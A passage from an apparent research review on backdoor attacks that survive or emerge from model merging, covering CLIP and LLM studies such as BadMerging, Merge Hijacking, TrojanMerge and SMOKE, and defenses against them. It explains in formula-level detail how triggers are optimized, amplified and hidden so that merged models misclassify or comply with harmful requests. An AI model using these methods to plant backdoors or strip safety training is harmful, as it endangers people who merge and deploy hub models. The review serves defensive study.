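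For averaging to work, the backdoors must also differ. Li and colleagues merged four models in which each of two backdoors occurred twice, and the ASRs were exactly the same as with two models. This is expected if the duplicates are copies, since (A + A + B + B)/4 equals (A + B)/2. Several uploaders could plausibly train on the same poisoned public dataset without knowing it. A backdoor in the shared base model would be worse, because every fine-tune starts with it and averaging dilutes only the changes made afterward. Arora and colleagues neutralized the weight poisoning attack by Kurita's team, but they merged the affected models with others that had started from ordinary BERT.

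Finally, the defense assumes the attacker did not plan for merging. In the earlier example, an attacker who expected a weight of 1/6 could train the trigger to add 30 instead of 10, so it would still add 5 after averaging. Longer training may have a similar effect by accident. When Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through the data with a clean one trained for three, the ASR was 67.3%, much higher than for other combinations of training lengths. Merging all six models largely removed this problem in 200 randomly chosen combinations, but none of those backdoors had been built to survive a merge. Later that year, *BadMerging*, by Zhang and colleagues, introduced backdoors that were.

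## Backdoors built to survive merging

An attacker who uploads a backdoored model cannot control the merging coefficient, because whoever merges the models chooses it later. In *BadMerging*, published in August 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this weakens ordinary backdoors, then designed a backdoor to work at any coefficient between 0 and 1.

The experiments used versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into comparable vectors. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name whose vector has the largest inner product with the picture's vector. Fine-tuning changes only the image encoder, so each class name keeps the same vector in every fine-tuned model. In the main experiments, the attacker contributes a model for one task, and the user merges it with five clean models that recognize cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. Four earlier attacks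 had attack success rates (ASRs) of 89% to 100% before merging. After merging, the ASRs of three of them were below 10%. The ASR of the fourth, which optimizes its trigger during training, fell to between 3% and 28%, depending on the task and the merging method.

The attacker's influence on the merged model is a single term:

θ_merged = θ_pre + Δθ_clean + λ Δθ_adv

Here θ_pre is the base model, Δθ_clean is the combined contribution of the clean models, Δθ_adv is the attacker's task vector and λ is its coefficient. When λ is 1, the vectors of triggered pictures form a cluster that the model assigns to the target class. As λ falls to 0, where none of the attacker's training remains, each picture's vector moves gradually toward the position that fits the picture's own content.

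### A trigger for every coefficient

Zhang and colleagues make the attack work at both ends of this path and then train for the values between. At coefficient 0, the attacker's training has no effect, so the trigger alone has to cause the misclassification. The attacker therefore searches for a patch, covering 1% of the picture, that makes the unmodified base model choose the target class as often as possible. This is a universal adversarial pattern, like those Wang and Zhao found behind some attacks on distillation. For coefficient 1, the attacker fine-tunes the model on ordinary pictures and on patched pictures labelled as the target class.

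The feature-interpolation loss covers the coefficients in between. For a picture x′ that contains the patch, it mixes the vectors from two image encoders:

F = p · V_adv(x′) + (1 − p) · V_pre(x′)

L_BD = − log P(c | F)

V_adv is the encoder that the attacker is training, V_pre is the base model's encoder, and P(c | F) is the probability of the target class c when the model compares F with the class names. The number p changes at random from step to step and stands in for the unknown coefficient.

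Suppose the patch almost fools the base model on one picture. The target class trails the correct one by 1 point there and leads by 4 in the attacker's model. With p = 0.1, its lead in the mixture is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5, and the attack fails. The loss increases the lead in the attacker's model, and once that lead reaches 10, the target class leads by 0.1 in the mixture. With an arbitrary patch, the target class might trail by 20 in the base model, and the attacker's model would need a lead of more than 180. The loss can therefore do little unless the trigger already comes close to fooling the base model.

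Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the curved boundary of the target class, which means a path between two points in the class may leave it. But when the scores are inner products, the boundaries are flat, and a straight path between two such points stays inside. The real path is only roughly straight, so a wide margin at its attacker's end should help in either case.

### Why the base model can stand in for unknown partners

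At coefficient 0, the merged model still contains the partners' task vectors, which the attacker has never seen, so Zhang and colleagues tune the patch on the base model. To justify this, they measured the cosine between task vectors from different tasks, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.042, an angle of about 88 degrees. They infer that the partners' changes barely affect how the model processes pictures from the attacker's task.

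A direct test supports this, although near-orthogonal weights do not guarantee it. Patches tuned on the base model also fooled merges of the clean partners on 96% to 98% of pictures from the attacker's task. Giving the attacker the partners' actual weights raised the full attack's success rate only from 98.1% to 100%.

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs), in percent, when the attacker's task is CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. RegMean chooses weights that keep each layer's output close to the original models' outputs, AdaMerging learns a coefficient for each layer, and Surgery adds a small correction module to AdaMerging.

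| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Optimized patch only | 0.5 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 | 11.5 |
| Interpolation loss only | 100 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| BadMerging, on-task | 100 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| BadMerging, off-task | – | 96.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 95.0 | 90.8 |

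If the attacker uses the patch alone and contributes a clean CIFAR100 model, the patch works 18.2% of the time under task arithmetic, compared with 96% when the merge contains no CIFAR100 model. Clean training on a task evidently makes the model more resistant to the patch. The full attack removes that resistance and adds a learned link between the patch and the target class, so it is more than an adversarial pattern. Merging with the backdoored model left average accuracy on ordinary pictures at 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for an all-clean merge.

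### Attacking someone else's task

An on-task attack targets a class in the attacker's own task, and an off-task attack targets a class in another contributor's task. In an off-task attack, for example, an attacker who uploads a CIFAR100 model might want the merged model to classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. This is possible because the vector for "stop sign" is the same in every CLIP fine-tune. The attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it (five in these experiments), but no other data from the traffic-sign task.

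The attacker uses randomly chosen class names in place of the ones they don't know. A trigger that moves pictures closer to "stop sign" than to several hundred unrelated names will probably also move them closer to it than to the real alternatives. The model already classifies the five pictures correctly, which gives the search for a trigger nothing to change, so the attacker crops them and alters the crops slightly until the base model misclassifies them. The off-task ASR was between 89% and 100% across target classes from five tasks and all five merging methods.

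The on-task attack's success rate fell slowly as more tasks were merged, from 100% with two tasks to 92.5% with eight. Attack success rates were 8 to 10 points lower on a CLIP encoder with about three times as many parameters. All these tests used image classifiers and merged at most eight tasks.

### Amplifying a small backdoor

Zhang's attacker updates every weight of the image encoder, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, repeated the attack with LoRA. The merged model's on-task ASR fell from 98.6% to 47–59%, depending on the adapter's rank, and its off-task ASR fell from 98.3% to 30–42%. They think this is probably because LoRA changes the weights too little. The backdoored model's distance from the base was 5.3 with LoRA at rank 8 and 129 with full fine-tuning.

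Their solution is to train a clean adapter as well and amplify the difference between the two resulting models:

θ_upload = θ_clean + s (θ_backdoored − θ_clean)

To counter dilution from merging, an attacker can amplify the difference between the backdoored and clean models' weights. If a weight is 0.50 in the clean model and 0.52 in the backdoored one, multiplying the difference by an amplification factor s of 5 and adding it to the clean weight gives 0.60. Subtracting the clean weights removes most of what both models learned about the ordinary task, so amplification strengthens the backdoor much more than the rest.

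In merges of six models, LoBAM's attack success rates (ASRs) were 95% to 100% with simple averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. AdaMerging was more resistant, with ASRs of 71% to 90%, but not on a smaller CLIP encoder. In merges of eight models with task arithmetic, ASRs were still at least 92%.

Yin and colleagues limit the amplification so that the uploaded model does not stand out. At one setting, the backdoored model's distance from the base was 57, compared with about 62 for clean, fully fine-tuned models. A user who checked only the size of the update would see nothing unusual, although much stronger amplification would make the model detectable this way.

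To show that selective amplification matters, they also multiplied all the backdoored model's weights by the same factor, and the ASR dropped to nearly zero. This is a weak comparison because it scales the base model's weights too, which damages the whole network. Scaling only the task vector would have been a fairer test. The main experiments report only ASRs, so they do not show how much amplification reduces ordinary accuracy.

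### Adding and subtracting the same vector

Users can also subtract a task vector, which makes a model worse at the corresponding task. Ilharco and colleagues used this to make a language model's output less toxic. Subtraction reverses an ordinary backdoor along with everything else in the vector. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, designed a task vector with a backdoor for each operation:

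τ = α₁ τ₁ − α₂ τ₂

Adding τ gives the model the backdoor in τ₁, while subtracting it flips the signs and gives the model the one in τ₂. The attacker chooses α₁ and α₂, which set the balance between the two parts, so that the attack works over a range of coefficients. If both parts were trained in the same way, their ordinary skills would cancel out and the vector would be useless for its advertised task. Hsu and colleagues therefore train τ₁ on clean and triggered examples but τ₂ on triggered examples alone. They also give the two parts different triggers and usually different target classes to keep them from interfering with each other.

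On traffic signs, adding a vector of this kind gave 99.2% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Subtracting it reduced accuracy to 4.0%, as the user would want, but the ASR was still 100%.

The subtraction result may not be a backdoor in the usual sense. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, several of the subtracted models scored exactly 10.00% on clean pictures, and on CIFAR-100 some scored exactly 1.00%. A model that gives every picture the same label would get these scores. This is plausible because every training example for τ₂ has both the trigger and the target label, so nothing teaches the model to give that label only when the trigger is present. If the constant label is the target class, the false trigger rate would be close to 100%. The attack also matters less after subtraction, since few people would use a model for a task they had just tried to remove.

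The addition result does not have this problem, but it depends on the number of partners. With three clean tasks in the merge, a small patch trigger had an ASR of 14%, and a stronger version of the trigger raised it to 50%. With seven clean tasks, the ASR fell sharply in most configurations. Hsu and colleagues argue that users have little reason to merge so many tasks at a high coefficient, because doing so also damages ordinary accuracy. They also tested text classification with five language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each merged with one clean partner. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, ASRs ranged from 93% to 99.9% after addition and from 92% to 99.5% after subtraction.

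### Merging language models

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on models that write text, where backdoors designed for CLIP do not automatically work. Its trigger makes the model output a fixed word whatever task the user has given it. The attacker does not know which tasks the merged model will handle, so the backdoor must not depend on any one of them.

The attacker starts with several small public datasets (four in the main experiments) unrelated to the partners' tasks. The attacker trains one copy of the base model on a clean version of these datasets and another on a poisoned version, then subtracts the clean copy's weights from the poisoned copy's. This cancels most of the changes from ordinary training and leaves a backdoor vector.

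This vector still contains noise, so the attacker randomly sets some of its entries to zero, keeping large entries more often than small ones. To compensate, the attacker divides each remaining entry by its probability of being kept. An entry of 0.06 with a 60% chance of being kept becomes either 0.10 or zero, so its average stays at 0.06. The attacker then scales up the sparse vector and adds it to the base model. Finally, the attacker trains the model on partly poisoned data to teach it the task it will be advertised for on the model hub.

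Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on three tasks and merged the results: recognizing paraphrases (the attacker's task), matching questions with answers, and detecting hate speech. The table shows results, in percent, after merging by task arithmetic. The attack success rate (ASR) was the same on all three tasks.

| Attack | ASR | Accuracy, paraphrases | Accuracy, questions | Accuracy, hate speech |
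|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.8 | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| BadNets | 0 | 68.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 |
| LoBAM, weaker | 0.4 | 54.6 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| LoBAM, stronger | 100 | 50.6 | 71.8 | 60.8 |
| Merge Hijacking | 100 | 74.4 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Ordinary poisoning had an ASR of 100% before merging and 0% afterward. LoBAM's backdoor survived only at a strength that ruined much of the merged model's accuracy. A careful user would have rejected the uploaded model before merging, because it scored 0% on its advertised task. BadMerging had an ASR of 0% even before merging, so the test couldn't show whether its backdoor would survive. Yuan and colleagues think the attack failed because its interpolation loss doesn't suit this kind of model.

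Three other merging methods, which discard part of each task vector before combining them, weakened Merge Hijacking slightly. Its ASR was 92% to 93% with Model Breadcrumbs, 94% to 95% with DARE and 95% to 97% with DELLA. With task arithmetic, ASR stayed at 100% as the number of merged tasks rose from two to six. When the coefficients summed to one, the attack worked well when the backdoored model's weight was 0.2 but poorly at lower weights, where the model was also bad at its advertised task.

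Removing the sparsifying step cut the ASR from 100% to about 33%. Removing the final training left the ASR at 100% but lowered accuracy on all three tasks, by 12 points on the question task. The effect of enlarging the vector is harder to explain. Without enlargement, the backdoor worked every time on the two partners' tasks but never on the attacker's own, and enlarging the vector closed this gap.

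The tests are small, with about 500 training and 500 test examples per task. The target output is also unusually easy to plant, because it is the same word in every task. But the attack also worked in merges with published models fine-tuned for mathematics and programming, including one from NVIDIA. Fine-tuning the merged model on 300 clean examples and then pruning it left the attack success rate at 100%. Using another language model to reword each input, which often deletes the trigger, reduced the rate to 38–45%.

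### Treating the backdoor as a vector

LoBAM and Merge Hijacking both subtract a clean fine-tune from a backdoored one. In October 2025, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, made this difference their main subject:

BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The backdoored and clean models used to compute a backdoor vector must have learned the same task from the same base. Adding a larger multiple of the vector to a clean CLIP model steeply raised the attack success rate (ASR) and hardly changed the model's ordinary accuracy. Subtracting the vector weakened the backdoor.

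One backdoor can also strengthen another. When Pawlak and colleagues added a second attack's vector, the first attack's ASR rose, even when the second patch had a different pattern or was in a different corner of the image. The effect was smaller when the attacks had different target classes or came from different tasks. The vector of a plain BadNets patch strengthened a BadMerging backdoor, but the BadMerging vector did not strengthen the BadNets backdoor.

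To make a more durable attack, Pawlak and colleagues subtract each of several clean fine-tuned models from a backdoored one, which gives several versions of its backdoor vector. They then add the versions together, keeping only the weights where every version has the same sign. For example, changes of +0.02, +0.03 and +0.01 to a weight give a combined change of +0.06, but changes of +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03 give zero. Random differences between training runs often change sign from one version to another, so this procedure favors changes that belong to the backdoor.

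They tested it in a demanding setting, merging one backdoored model with nine clean models trained for the same task, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The table shows ASRs in percent, averaged over five target classes.

| Attack | CIFAR100, single vector | CIFAR100, combined | ImageNet100, single vector | ImageNet100, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 29.5 |
| BadMerging | 27.3 | 97.2 | 84.0 | 100.0 |
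| BadMerging, with defense | 16.6 | 89.2 | 65.3 | 99.9 |

The single-vector results for BadMerging are much lower than those of Zhang's team, who reported attack success rates above 90% for merges of models trained on the same task. The choice of target class may explain part of the gap, because the CIFAR100 figure has a standard deviation of 12 points. Even so, a BadMerging backdoor does not reliably survive merging with many models trained on the same task.

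Combining vectors may help partly because the procedure adds the versions instead of averaging them, which amplifies the backdoor, much as LoBAM does. As a control, Pawlak and colleagues kept the same number of weights but chose them at random. On CIFAR100, this raised the ASR only to 35.9%, so the choice of weights matters too.

The defense in the table's last row, Injection BV Subtraction, uses the similarity between backdoors. The user plants a backdoor with a known pattern in their own model, computes its backdoor vector and subtracts a multiple of it from the merge. The user doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, target class or data. At a higher strength than in the table, the defense reduced the ASR of single-vector BadMerging to 11.1% on CIFAR100 and 50.7% on ImageNet100, and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. At the same strength, it reduced the ASR of the combined vector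 from 97.2% to 64.9% on CIFAR100, but left it at 99.1% on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues report identical results under the defense for vectors combined from four and from five versions, so one set may be a copying error. They describe the defense as a simple baseline. When Hsu and colleagues tried it on BadTV, it stopped the version of the attack with a plain patch, but the other versions still had ASRs of 83% or more.

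Pawlak and colleagues trace the weakness of merging to the shared base model, which every contributor can inspect. An attacker can search it for patterns that already fool it, and these patterns keep working in models made from it. In their tests, such a pattern still fooled merges of clean models trained for different tasks. When all the clean models had learned the attacker's task, the pattern became less effective as more of them were merged, consistent with the resistance seen in Zhang's experiments. Hiding the base model would not be practical, because contributors need it to make models that can be merged.

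This explains BadMerging well, but other results in the same work show that an attacker can succeed without such a pattern. With five clean partners instead of nine, a combined vector for the plain BadNets patch had an ASR of 100% on both datasets, whether the partners had learned the attacker's task or other tasks. Merge Hijacking also used a rare word as its trigger, without optimizing it against the base. These attackers used the base only as a starting point for fine-tuning, as honest contributors do, and relied on isolating and enlarging the backdoor. Making a base model resistant to adversarial patches would therefore not protect merges from this second kind of attack.

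## Models that turn harmful only when merged

The backdoors that Zhang and colleagues designed to survive merging already work in the model the attacker uploads, as does the one in Merge Hijacking, so a tester who knew the trigger could catch them before the merge. Since 2025, researchers have also built models that pass this test because their harmful behavior appears only after someone merges them.

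Merging does not usually make models harmful by accident. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from a pool of five language models and tested the ten merged models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. They complied with almost none of the requests. However, a survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its components did.

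### How harmless updates can add up

Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer only if the trigger adds more than 4 to that answer's score. The trigger adds 3 in each of two fine-tuned models, so neither gives the attacker's answer. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 adds both updates in full, so the trigger adds 6 in the merged model, which then gives the attacker's answer. Averaging the updates would leave the effect at 3, below the threshold.

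To succeed under averaging, the attacker needs an effect that is not proportional to the weights. Suppose the trigger's effect is the product of one weight in an early layer and one in a later layer. The first model has the values 6 and 0, and the second has 0 and 6. Both products are zero, so even testing either model with the exact trigger reveals no effect. The averaged model has the values 3 and 3, and their product is 9.

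An attacker can also hide a harmful update by adding a second change that offsets it. If the other model contains the opposite of that second change, merging the models cancels the second change and leaves the harmful update.

Testing each component separately cannot rule out any of these cases, and testing every combination in advance isn't practical. Twelve models can form 4,083 combinations of two or more, including 66 pairs, and users can merge each combination with different methods and coefficients.

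### Two components trained as a pair

In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MergeBackdoor, an attack in which models turn harmful only when merged. In their conference slides, they compare earlier attacks to sewage in beer, where one bad ingredient spoils the mixture, and MergeBackdoor to Mentos and Coke, which react only when combined.

The attacker supplies two components and trains them together, temporarily merging them at each step. Training pushes each component, when used alone, to give the correct answer whether or not the trigger is present. It pushes the merged model to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Corrections to the merged model pass back to both components, so they learn weights that produce the backdoor only when combined.

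The team tested image classifiers, BERT, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B on 12 datasets in total. Before merging, the attack success rate (ASR) was no higher than chance, and ordinary accuracy was close to that of normally trained models. After merging, the ASR was nearly 100%. The language-model components were LoRA adapters, so adapters that are harmless separately can be harmful when merged.

Wang and colleagues tested simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, which drops part of each task vector at random and scales up the rest. The attack success rate stayed high at every setting where the merged model still did its ordinary tasks well, so a user could not remove the backdoor by changing the settings without losing the benefit of merging. The backdoor also survived when the team added clean models to the merge. The attacker therefore doesn't need to control the other models, but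 the merge must include both trained components. Existing detectors did not reliably flag either component before merging, and the team recommends checking the merged model.

### Losing safety training without a trigger

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack the training that makes chat models refuse harmful requests. Once someone merges the two source models, the merged model complies with harmful requests from anyone. Their method, TrojanMerge, uses no trigger, so the result is not a backdoor in the strict sense.

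The attacker first finds a change ΔW that makes a model stop refusing when subtracted from certain weight matrices in its feed-forward layers. A model altered this way would fail any safety test, so the attacker splits the change into two parts that add up to 2ΔW and subtracts one part from each model. If U₁ and U₂ are the original matrices, averaging the altered ones gives

½(U₁ − ΔU₁) + ½(U₂ − ΔU₂) = ½(U₁ + U₂) − ΔW

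The two parts amount to ΔW + D and ΔW − D, where D disguises ΔW and cancels when the parts are averaged. For example, if ΔW changes a weight by 0.02 and D is 0.05, the parts are 0.07 and −0.03. The attacker chooses the parts so that, on harmful requests, each altered matrix still produces a vector in nearly the same direction as before and the model keeps refusing. The attacker also imposes a condition meant to protect the model's ordinary abilities.

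The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that got a harmful answer. Each pair of figures is for the two source models.

| Model family | Original sources | Altered sources | Merge of originals | Merge of altered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 / 8.1 | 26.3 / 29.0 | 1.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 / 1.9 | 23.3 / 3.1 | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 / 21.9 | 23.1 / 26.2 | 24.0 | 85.4 |

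Li and colleagues describe the altered sources as about as safe as the originals, but three of the six became much less safe. They also lost 5 to 16 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Merges of the altered sources scored 7 to 10 points lower than merges of the originals. A user who compared an altered model with its original would have good reason to reject the altered one.

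Averaged over the three families, the harmful-answer rate was 79.4% with task arithmetic, 79.1% with TIES, 77.1% with DARE and 73.6% with KnOTS, which aligns the updates before merging them. These figures favor the attacker, because the team searched for any merging settings it had not specified and chose those that gave the highest rate. With Llama 3, the rate fell to 14.2% when DARE dropped 80% of each task vector.

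Unequal weights also weaken the attack, because the disguises no longer fully cancel. If the first model has weight x and the second 1 − x, the merge still contains (2x − 1)D. At x = 0.6, a fifth of the disguise remains, and Mistral's harmful-answer rate was 84.8%. At x = 0.9, four fifths remains, and the rate was 46.9%. Scaling down the whole merged update also weakens the attack, since it shrinks ΔW. At a scale of 0.4, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 20.0% of requests.

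Li and colleagues also tried Safety-Aware Merging, which uses safety data to choose the merging weights. It gave almost all the weight to one model. They count this as a success for the attack because the defense could not produce a balanced merge. But the result would be roughly one of the source models, which is much safer than an equal merge.

All the experiments merged only two models, both supplied by the attacker, so they don't show whether a third model would disrupt the attack. Anyone can also detect the attack simply by testing the merged model on harmful requests, because it complies with them.

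### One component and unknown partners

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* presents SMOKE, an attack that requires only one malicious model in the merge. It assumes that the attacker knows the base model but not the other models or the merging method. The attacker uploads the malicious model and advertises it as a safety specialist. On its own, this model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, but after merging, the trigger makes the merged model comply.

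SMOKE explains this using a region of weights within which the model refuses triggered requests. Merging moves the weights by some distance, which may take a model near the region's edge out of the region but not one deep inside. The attacker's model must therefore be no farther from the edge than the merge can move it. SMOKE's proof that such models exist assumes that some merge moves the weights in a suitable direction, so only experiments can show whether merging with ordinary models does this.

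During training, the attacker uses random low-rank updates, which resemble LoRA adapters, in place of the unknown partner models. The attacker adjusts each update to make the backdoor as hard as possible to activate, then trains the model so that the backdoor works anyway. When the team skipped this adjustment on Llama, the attack success rate after merging was at most 12.5%. They think that without the adjustment, real partners, which have their own safety training, suppress the backdoor.

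The next table shows the results of merging the attacker's model with one clean specialist at a coefficient of 1. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests the model did not refuse, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Base model | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 0 | 92.5 / 10.8 | 92.5 / 16.7 | 90.8 / 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 / 0 | 86.7 / 2.5 | 85.8 / 4.2 | 87.5 / 4.2 |
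| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0 / 0 | 95.8 / 0 | 95.0 / 0 | 95.0 / 0 |

Adding a second clean specialist made little difference. These rates count every answer that contains no phrase from a list of refusals. When GPT-5.4 judged the content instead, the merged models gave harmful answers to 72% to 86% of triggered requests, and the attacker's model alone still gave none. By this measure, Gemma merged with TIES also gave harmful answers to 33.3% of requests without the trigger, compared with 4.2% in the table. The list includes ordinary words such as "never", so a harmful answer containing one counts as a refusal, which probably explains the gap.

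The merged model can still look like an improvement. On Llama, the team added the attacker's model to a merge of a programming model and a multilingual one. The safety score on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 73.8% to 83.3%. The programming score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%, and the multilingual score by about one point. A user who tested this merge without the trigger would probably conclude that the safety specialist had made the model safer.

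BEAT, a detector meant to distinguish triggered requests from ordinary ones, scored little better than chance (50%) on the attacker's models, which refuse both kinds, and between 94% and 100% on the merged models. It could help a service block an attack in progress, but the test supplied requests containing the trigger, and someone checking a model before an attack would not have those.

### What weakens SMOKE

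SMOKE depends on the attacker's model having enough weight in the merge. In the simple averages described earlier, the backdoor worked with two or three models but mostly failed with four or more. When every model had a coefficient of 1 instead, the ASR stayed around 95% with up to six models. However, the merge of six also complied with 24% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the merge of seven with 92.5%. The team did not test the same merges without the attacker's model, so it is unclear how much of this compliance that model caused.

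A model near the edge of the safe region is also sensitive to changes other than merging. When the team stored the Llama model's weights in 8 bits, the model complied with 91.7% of triggered requests and 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger. A hub might therefore notice the problem by testing a compressed copy, even without knowing the trigger, but the team did not try this as a detection method.

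Other changes had mixed effects. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on 200 examples of safe behavior switched the backdoor on before any merge, with an ASR of 95.8%. Pruning the smallest tenth of its weights before merging reduced the ASR after merging to zero. Pruning the merged model instead gave an ASR of 25% for task arithmetic and 2.5% for DARE, but 81.7% for TIES.

### Will a victim pick the right models?

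An attack that needs two particular models in the same merge is much less likely to succeed by chance than one that needs only one. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected 12 public fine-tunes for each of four base models. If a user picked two models at random from a pool of that size, the chance of getting both of an attacker's models would be 1 in 66, compared with 1 in 6 for getting one particular model. In a pool of 100, the chances would be 1 in 4,950 and 1 in 50. Larger merges make both more likely. A random six of the 12 would include a given pair 23% of the time and a given model half the time.

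Users don't choose which models to merge at random, and an attacker can influence their choice. *MergeBench* (2025) found few good open models for specialties other than mathematics and programming, and some models with the same base cannot be merged because their architectures or tokenizers differ. An attacker who offered two good, compatible models for neglected specialties, and recommended merging them, could make it fairly likely that users would merge the required pair. The quality losses in TrojanMerge would make this difficult, but MergeBackdoor's components were about as accurate as ordinary models.

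SMOKE needs only one popular upload, and merging is in demand. The SMOKE team counted more than 160 merged derivatives of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. The merge settings people use may also help the attack. Of the six merging methods that Hitit and colleagues tested, only task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 reliably improved on the base model, and SMOKE works well at that setting. But the improvement was usually below 1% and was reliable only when a moderate number of models were merged. In the SMOKE team's tests, merges of six or more models at that coefficient were visibly unsafe even without the trigger.

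The person who makes the merge is therefore in the best position to test it, because no one else knows the exact combination of models and coefficients. An ordinary safety test of the merged model would expose TrojanMerge but could easily miss SMOKE and MergeBackdoor, because with those attacks the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

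## Defenses designed for merged models

Someone who merges models for different tasks may have downloaded only one model for each task, without its training data. They don't know whether any of the models has a backdoor or what its trigger would be. They also want every task to keep working, so they can't dilute a suspect model by merging it with five others. A defense has to weaken the backdoor without removing useful changes that may be in the same weights.

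### Persistence and spread

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (October 2024), Yang, Tang and colleagues examined how existing merging methods perform when some of the models have backdoors. They fine-tuned CLIP on six image tasks, planted backdoors in the models for aerial scenes and land use, and merged all six.

They looked for backdoor succession, where after merging a backdoor still works on the task of the model that introduced it, and backdoor transfer, where the attack success rate (ASR) also rises on a task whose own model was clean. The table shows the results in percent, including those of their defense, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM). The model for house numbers was clean. Concrete AdaMerging is a version of AdaMerging that also learns which weight changes to leave out.

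| Models | Accuracy, six tasks | ASR, aerial scenes | ASR, land use | ASR, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clean models | 91.2 | 42.1 | 24.4 | 36.2 |
| Simple averaging | 71.5 | 86.2 | 100.0 | 73.2 |
| AdaMerging | 85.5 | 54.9 | 91.5 | 38.2 |
| Concrete AdaMerging | 85.9 | 46.0 | 95.7 | 44.7 |
| DAM | 85.2 | 43.4 | 85.6 | 47.1 |

The land-use results are strong evidence of succession, but the evidence for transfer is weaker. Simple averaging doubled the ASR on house numbers, but it also cut ordinary accuracy on that task from 96.3% to 66.0%, and a trigger can more easily change the output of a model that is bad at the task. AdaMerging kept 92.5% accuracy on house numbers, and the ASR rose by only two points. Transfer was clearer when four of the six models had backdoors, because AdaMerging then had the same accuracy on house numbers but an ASR of 54.3%. Yang and colleagues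 think transfer happens when a backdoor uses weights that several tasks share.

### Masking the shared weights

DAM multiplies every task vector by a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each weight. Where the mask is 0, the merged model keeps the base model's weight, so the method depends on the base being clean. The design has one mask for changes that make the tasks interfere and another for changes that a trigger relies on. In practice, Yang and colleagues train a single mask for both purposes.

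Training repeats three steps. DAM first adjusts the merging coefficients to make the merged model confident about unlabeled images from all six tasks. It then searches for one pattern per task to stand in for the unknown trigger. Finally, it updates the mask to reduce

L = L(clean images) + α L(images with the pattern)

The loss is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. With two classes, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give an entropy of about 0.10, while equal probabilities give 0.69. Computing entropy requires no labels, but it is low for any confident prediction, right or wrong, and a backdoored model is often very confident about the attacker's class. In the published formulas, both the pattern and the mask are chosen to lower this loss, which does not directly move the model's prediction back toward the correct class.

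This may help explain the uneven results. DAM brought the ASR on aerial scenes close to the clean model's rate but left the land-use backdoor largely intact. Its average accuracy was 0.7 points lower than Concrete AdaMerging's, and accuracy on car recognition fell from 75.0% to 69.3%. With four backdoored models, DAM lowered the average ASR on their tasks from 44.5% to 34.0%, compared with 22.4% for clean models.

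Adding a second model for each suspect task lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than DAM's mask did. When Yang and colleagues added one clean model for each of the two backdoored tasks, simple averaging had an average ASR of 29.5% over all six tasks. DAM had an average ASR of 35.8% without the extra models and 24.5% with them.

They also tested BadMerging against DAM, and the average attack success rate rose by only about one point. This is weak evidence that DAM stops the attack, because they don't report how well it worked without DAM, and an average over six tasks can hide a successful attack on one of them. BadMerging also isn't designed to evade DAM.

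### Replacing parts of a suspect model

A user who wants to repair only one model can change it more drastically. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who has trained a model on untrusted data and later learns that it has a backdoor. The developer repairs it by replacing some of its weight matrices with those of another model for a similar task. Tong and colleagues call this guided module substitution in the version published in November 2025.

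Each layer of the models they used has six main weight matrices, four for attention and two in the feed-forward part. A 12-layer model has 72 of them, and there are about 5 × 10²¹ ways to choose which to replace. The method therefore starts with all of them replaced and restores the originals in groups, either one kind of matrix or one whole layer at a time. At each step it picks the option with the highest score:

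(1 − α)(fall in ASR) + α(1 − fall in accuracy)

With the usual α of 0.4, a substitution that lowers the ASR by 90 points and accuracy by 4 points scores 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.92. One that lowers the ASR by 95 points and accuracy by 20 scores 0.89, so the method selects the first.

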